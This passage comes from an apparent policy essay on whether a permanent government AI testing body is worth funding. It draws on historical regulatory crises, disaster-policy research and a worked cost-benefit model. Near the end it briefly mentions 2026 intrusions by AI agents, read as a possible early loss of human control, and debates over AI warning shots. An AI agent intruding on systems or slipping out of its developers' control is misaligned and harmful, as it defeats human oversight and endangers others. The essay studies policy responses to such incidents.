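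Anthropic circulated its own lighter bill, which *Politico* published in October. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could arguably make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is under existing law. He also feared that passing it would use up the political opportunity for a stronger law. A defender could answer that a modest law might get 60 votes and a president's signature, and that Congress could strengthen it later, as it did with the drug law. That answer holds only if the law leaves the government's existing powers in place.

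The tests are poor, which is perhaps the best reason for Congress to go slowly. If it required every developer to pass evaluations that nobody yet knows how to run well, companies might learn to pass them without becoming safer, and officials might defend a bad test for years, as the Treasury did with its fusible alloy. This is a good argument against writing particular tests into a statute and for giving CAISI more money. It is a much weaker argument against requiring companies to report incidents and to keep unreleased models off other people's computers, because neither duty depends on measuring what a model can do.

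## What the cases share, where they differ and what they can prove

Congress has not yet passed a law on AI safety, so the case for keeping a testing body ready still depends mainly on older disasters. The table gives brief answers to the four questions for each disaster and for the AI incidents.

| Case | What existed before | What it did in the crisis | What in the rules traces back to it | Likely result without it |
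|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboats, 1838 | Franklin Institute: finished experiments, no powers | Little | The outline of inspection; more detail in 1852 | A similar law in 1838 |
| Antitoxin, 1902 | Hygienic Laboratory: staff and methods, no powers | Little | No test in the act; a potency standard in 1905 | Licensing, but a later or disputed standard |
| Sulfanilamide, 1938 | FDA: inspectors, chemists, power to seize | Recovered most of the elixir | Most drug provisions | More deaths and a weaker law |
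| Thalidomide, United States, 1962 | FDA: reviewers who could hold a drug back | Had kept the drug off the market | Much of the law, including the effectiveness rule | More victims, perhaps less trust in the FDA |
| Thalidomide, Britain | No reviewing body | Nothing | Procedures learned from a committee set up afterwards | Britain had none, and licensing began in 1971 |
| Thalidomide, West Germany | Federal Health Office: a register of medicines | Could not reject a drug as dangerous | Little | Probably much the same |
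| Polio vaccine, 1955 | Vaccine laboratory: staff, records, licensing power | Had released the vaccine; helped correct the tests | Revised test requirements | A slower correction |
| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | MMS: permits and inspectors, few deepwater experts | Had approved the well | The rule on safety management | Similar rules, taken from industry standards |
| AI incidents, 2026 | CAISI: six small teams, no powers | No visible part | No law yet; duties in some bills | Apparently much the same |

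Most explanations of the harm came from outsiders. The polio vaccine failure was the only case in which federal health officials did much of the explaining themselves, and even then they relied on university scientists. The testing bodies had more effect on the rules than on explaining the harm, often on details or on how officials carried out a law after it had passed.

The nine rows provide less evidence than nine independent cases would, because some of them are connected. The FDA appears twice, and it had reviewers in 1962 because of the 1938 law. The 1955 vaccine laboratory was the successor to the 1902 antitoxin laboratory. Three rows concern the same drug.

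The effects of skill and legal power are also hard to separate. The FDA and the vaccine laboratory, which had both, achieved the most. The Franklin Institute and CAISI had only skill, while MMS had legal power but too little skill. Testers probably need both, but there are too few cases to show how much each contributed.

### Disasters that changed nothing

Most of these cases are well known because a law followed, which makes them a poor sample. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a testing body existed in 32 of 40 disasters, and that one disaster in four led to a strong law whether or not there was a testing body. Eight of the ten strong laws would then have followed disasters where a testing body existed. A historian who studied only those ten laws would naturally credit the testing bodies, although they had made no difference. The historian could discover the mistake only by also studying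 the 30 disasters that led to no strong law.

Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) acknowledge this problem in *Recalibrating risk*, saying that they chose crises after which rules usually did change. They suggest that mass shootings in the United States and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy produced no significant change in regulation. They also cite a major reform that no crisis preceded, the 1990 programme to reduce acid rain.

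Some of the cases also count against the readiness argument. A prepared bill, rather than a laboratory, helped Congress pass the oil spill law of 1990. Britain had no body reviewing new medicines in 1961 but had a respectable licensing law seven years later. In 2010 and 2026 the United States had a specialised body, but Congress passed no safety law, at least in the months that followed.

Choosing cases from a list of disasters can also hide a testing body's successes. When a reviewer stops a harmful product, usually nobody learns how many people it would have hurt. Kelsey's caution became famous because thalidomide injured children in countries that had allowed it.

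### Broader studies of disasters and policy

In his 2006 book *Lessons of Disaster*, Thomas Birkland looked beyond whether a law passes and distinguished simple policy change from learning, in which policymakers take in something new (Reiners, 2007, *Review of Lessons of Disaster*). For earthquakes and hurricanes, he examined *New York Times* coverage from 1990 to 2002 and the history of federal disaster laws since 1950.

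He found that experts had learned a good deal but governments had acted on little of it. Engineers and social scientists favoured mitigation, which means limiting damage beforehand through measures such as building codes and limits on where people build. One study he cites estimated that each dollar spent on mitigation brought four dollars in benefits. But politicians gained more from sending immediate aid, and from 1988 to mid-1996 federal spending on the main mitigation programme was less than 2 per cent of spending on general disaster relief.

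The earthquake programme is an especially useful comparison for CAISI. Congress created it in 1977 to support research, so the United States had a long-standing source of technical knowledge about a known danger. But building codes outside California usually had no earthquake provisions. The researchers had no power over the codes, and the local officials who did had more pressing concerns.

Even a promising programme could disappear quickly. In 1997 the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) started Project Impact, which helped communities prepare for disasters. When an earthquake did little damage in Seattle in 2001, supporters credited the project. The Bush administration ended it that year, and members of Congress failed to restore $25 million for it. Birkland thinks it was easy to end partly because it began as the FEMA director's initiative rather than a congressional mandate. CAISI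 has the same weakness, which writing it into law would at least reduce.

A crisis can also damage existing expertise. *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era* (Birkland, 2009) argues that this happened to FEMA after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The emergency response in New York and at the Pentagon had worked fairly well, and the obvious failures were in areas such as intelligence and immigration control. Congress nevertheless moved FEMA into the new Department of Homeland Security. Officials and contractors then designed a system run from Washington without using decades of research on how people and organisations behave in disasters. FEMA was less able to respond when Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005.

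Birkland concedes that Katrina might have overwhelmed even a strong FEMA, and that the agency's decline began before the 2001 attacks. Still, the example seriously weakens the claim that the best-prepared experts will guide policy once a window opens. After the attacks, people who knew, or claimed to know, about terrorism had more influence than people who knew about emergencies. In June 2026 the White House similarly gave the leading role in AI testing to intelligence and cybersecurity agencies.

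The broadest comparison is *Policy Shock* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues 2017), which contains ten case studies of how regulation changed after offshore oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises in the United States, Europe and Japan. The responses it describes range from cosmetic gestures to reorganised agencies and tighter standards.

*Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change* (Balleisen, 2014), an earlier presentation of the project, lists conditions that separate significant changes from cosmetic ones. One is how much work a government had already put into reforms that opponents had blocked. Others are how severe the harm is, whether there are clear villains and victims, whether people feel it could happen to them, and whether similar crises follow one another. The first condition supports the case for preparing before a crisis, but work on a blocked reform may consist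 of drafting bills and finding allies as much as running tests. The process often takes ten years or more.

The book recommends permanent expert agencies to investigate crises. The Institute for Government's *The Dutch Safety Board* describes one that can start investigations in many sectors and tries to draw lessons instead of assigning blame. Such an agency does a different job from CAISI, and a similar one for AI would need a legal right to see companies' records.

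A permanent agency can lose its skills too. Bennear (2014) quotes a document from a congressional hearing on the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents. According to the document, the chairman's leadership "drove away all the experienced investigators" and left the board unable to issue recommendations. A government could therefore pay for readiness for years and still lack experienced staff when a crisis comes.

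### Are laws made in a crisis bad laws?

Readiness would be worth less if laws made in a crisis tended to be bad however well anyone had prepared. Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, makes this argument about finance in the 2014 article *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law*. Romano says that legislators feel they must act before anyone understands what went wrong, so they take ready-made proposals that advocates had often designed for other problems. The American system then makes the resulting laws hard to repeal.

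Her examples include the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed a series of accounting scandals. Congress copied the act's rule on companies' internal controls from a 1991 banking law without working out what it would cost firms outside banking. It took eight years to exempt even the smallest companies from having auditors vouch for those controls. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, passed after the global financial crisis, required regulators to write 400 rules and carry out 87 studies. After one year, they had missed 104 rulemaking deadlines.

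Romano does not think a lack of expertise is the main problem, though those missed deadlines might suggest that the agencies needed more staff in advance. Her evidence is the Basel accords, international rules on how much capital banks must hold against losses. Expert regulators negotiated the second accord between 1998 and 2004, without a crisis forcing them to hurry, and they let banks use their own internal risk ratings. The accords also made it attractive to hold home mortgages and government debt, so banks in many countries bought similar assets and got into trouble together. Romano blames political bargaining and what she calls dynamic uncertainty, meaning that banks respond to a rule by changing their behaviour in ways regulators can't reliably predict.

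She proposes that crisis laws expire after about five or six years unless Congress renews them. Independent experts would review each law against criteria set when it passed, and Congress would have to vote on their recommendation. She also wants regulators to be able to grant exemptions and run small experiments. American states tried similar reviews of their agencies in the 1970s. Studies found that the reviews improved how some agencies worked, but many states gave them up because they took too much time and money.

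John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, defends crisis laws in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012). He thinks that ordinary investors can defeat organised business only when the public is angry, so business would have regained the advantage by the time a law came up for renewal. He also argues that regulators usually soften the worst provisions. Romano replies that unions and pension funds lobby hard in normal times too, and that it took an act of Congress to relax the rule on internal controls. She adds that if regulators are too close to business, a public vote in Congress is safer than leaving revisions to the regulators.

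The drug cases support parts of both arguments. If Congress had waited for calmer times in 1938, it might never have required evidence that new drugs were safe. The effectiveness rule of 1962 was the kind of ready-made proposal Romano distrusts, but it proved useful. The fusible-alloy alarm on steamboats, which the Treasury was slow to give up, supports her argument better. A review date makes more sense for a testing method like that than for a basic duty to report accidents.

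Romano (2024), in *Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law of Financial Regulation?*, later tested part of her theory on 25 important American banking laws passed between 1927 and 2010. She counted a law as crisis-driven if Congress passed it during a financial crisis or in the two years afterwards. Ten of the laws (40 per cent) met that definition, although the crisis periods covered only 21 of the 84 years (25 per cent). In her statistical model, the odds that Congress would pass an important banking law were almost four times as high in a crisis year. The crisis-driven laws also contained more regulation and were more complex.

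These results show when Congress tends to regulate, but they don't show that crisis laws are worse. Romano says that more regulation need not be bad policy. Who sits in Congress may explain some of the difference, since her follow-up study, *The Crisis-Driven Politics of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, found that crisis-driven laws tended to come from more liberal Congresses. Mahmood (2024) found that bank regulations in general had short-term costs but made banks safer and more profitable in the long run.

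Fifteen of Romano's 25 laws passed outside crises. *Financial Crises and Legislation* (Ohlrogge 2022) ranked laws differently and found that securities laws were strongly linked to crises, and banking laws much less so. It advises reformers not to wait for the next crisis. The same advice may apply to a testing body, whose knowledge could improve a law that Congress passes in an uneventful year.

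### When does readiness pay for itself?

A simple calculation shows what the readiness argument has to assume. Let *p* be the chance that a policy window opens in a given year. Let *H* be the harm that the country avoids because a prepared body makes the new rules faster and better, and let *C* be the yearly cost of keeping that body ready. Readiness pays if

*p* × *H* > *C*.

*H* covers only the difference that preparation makes, so it excludes any harm the country would have avoided anyway by hiring experts after the crisis.

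Suppose, using invented numbers, that the body costs $80 million a year, the chance of a window in any given year is 10 per cent, and preparation would avoid $2 billion of harm if one opened. The expected benefit is 0.10 × $2 billion = $200 million a year, well above the cost. The body would break even if preparation avoided $800 million of harm.

This assumes that officials listen and that the body's methods work on the technology in use at the time. If *u* is the chance that officials use the body, and *m* is the chance that its methods are then up to date, the expected benefit becomes *p* × *u* × *m* × *H*.

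| Chance of a window each year | Chance officials use the body | Chance its methods are current | Expected yearly benefit | Worth $80 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% | $200 million | Yes |
| 10% | 50% | 100% | $100 million | Yes |
| 10% | 50% | 60% | $60 million | No |
| 10% | 25% | 60% | $30 million | No |
| 25% | 50% | 60% | $150 million | Yes |

A body can therefore fail the test without being bad at its job. In the fourth row, giving officials a legal duty to consult the testers might raise the testers' chance of being heard from 25 to 50 per cent. That would double the benefit from $30 million to $60 million without adding any scientists, while bringing every method up to date would raise it only to $50 million.

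Outdated methods may also do harm, as the fusible alloy did. If bad advice in the third row led to rules costing $500 million, the expected benefit would fall from $60 million to 0.10 × 0.50 × (0.60 × $2,000 million − 0.40 × $500 million) = $50 million. Routine testing would add to the benefit. If it is worth $30 million a year, the third row comes to $90 million with no allowance for bad advice, and the body pays for itself.

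*H* is the hardest number to estimate, and none of the historical cases supplies it. People who expect a catastrophe from AI may put it in the trillions. At $2 trillion, a body with current methods would appear to be worth $200 million a year even if the chance of officials using it were only one in a thousand. Almost any other precaution would also appear worthwhile at that scale, so it makes more sense to compare a testing body with other uses of the money, such as enforcing rules on how companies contain unreleased models.

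### What may not carry over to AI

AI changes much faster than the products in the older cases. Manufacturers could measure antitoxin against the same reference serum for years, while tests for AI models soon become too easy. Developers can also train a model to do well on a known test, much as banks adjusted to the Basel rules. But a government that started from nothing after an incident would find it even harder to catch up, so rapid change strengthens the case for a body that tests models continuously.

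The older cases also allowed time to correct mistakes. Congress replaced a poor steamboat law after fourteen years and strengthened the drug law after twenty-four. People died in the meantime, but the country could learn from each disaster. If the first major AI disaster were large enough, there might be no chance to write a better law afterwards. A testing body would then be valuable mainly for finding the danger beforehand, and officials would have to act on a test result without waiting for deaths. Officials have seldom done this, although their alarm over Mythos in April 2026 shows that they can.

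People may not agree on what an AI incident means. The intrusions by OpenAI's agents can look like an early loss of human control or like careless engineering. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, a forum post, argues that a warning mostly affects people who have already thought about what it would mean. The post says several earlier warnings failed because even experts disagreed about what was happening. A trusted public laboratory could settle some of the facts if it could publish them, but it would have more trouble determining whether a small failure now makes a much larger one likely later.

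AI companies also have much of the expertise needed to test their models. Any good chemistry laboratory could analyse a bottle of elixir, but outsiders need the developer's help to study an unreleased AI model. Government testers can borrow knowledge from the companies, but relying on the companies' judgement is risky. Basel II relied on banks' own judgement of their risks and failed badly.

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, doubts that a warning would help much even if everyone noticed it. In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (Soares 2022), he uses COVID-19 as a test. After the pandemic, he and others hoped governments would ban gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily. This should have been easier than restraining AI, because governments often fund such research and only a few scientists want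 to do it. He says that campaigners achieved "approximately nothing". Anyone who expects governments to respond sensibly to an AI warning therefore has to explain why they would do better than they did after COVID-19.

Several people replied that COVID-19 was only one case. One pointed out that the US government had acted forcefully after September 11, dealt with the Y2K computer bug before it could cause a disaster, and paid to secure weapons in the former Soviet Union. This reader argued that whether governments act depends on things like whether a workable response already exists and whether influential people recommend it. Another said that campaigners for major laws normally expect to work for six to ten years, so Soares had given up too early. A defender of Soares answered that AI is a harder problem than any of these, and handling it would require governments to perform better than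 they ever have.

The events of 2026 are partial evidence against Soares's view, since the Trump administration responded within months. But he was asking whether governments would respond well, and no new federal law yet requires a company to keep its agents under control.

His example is also a problem for people who want more testing capacity. The United States already had large, expert health agencies in 2020, so a shortage of scientists can't explain why risky research continued. One of those agencies, the National Institutes of Health, funded some of it.
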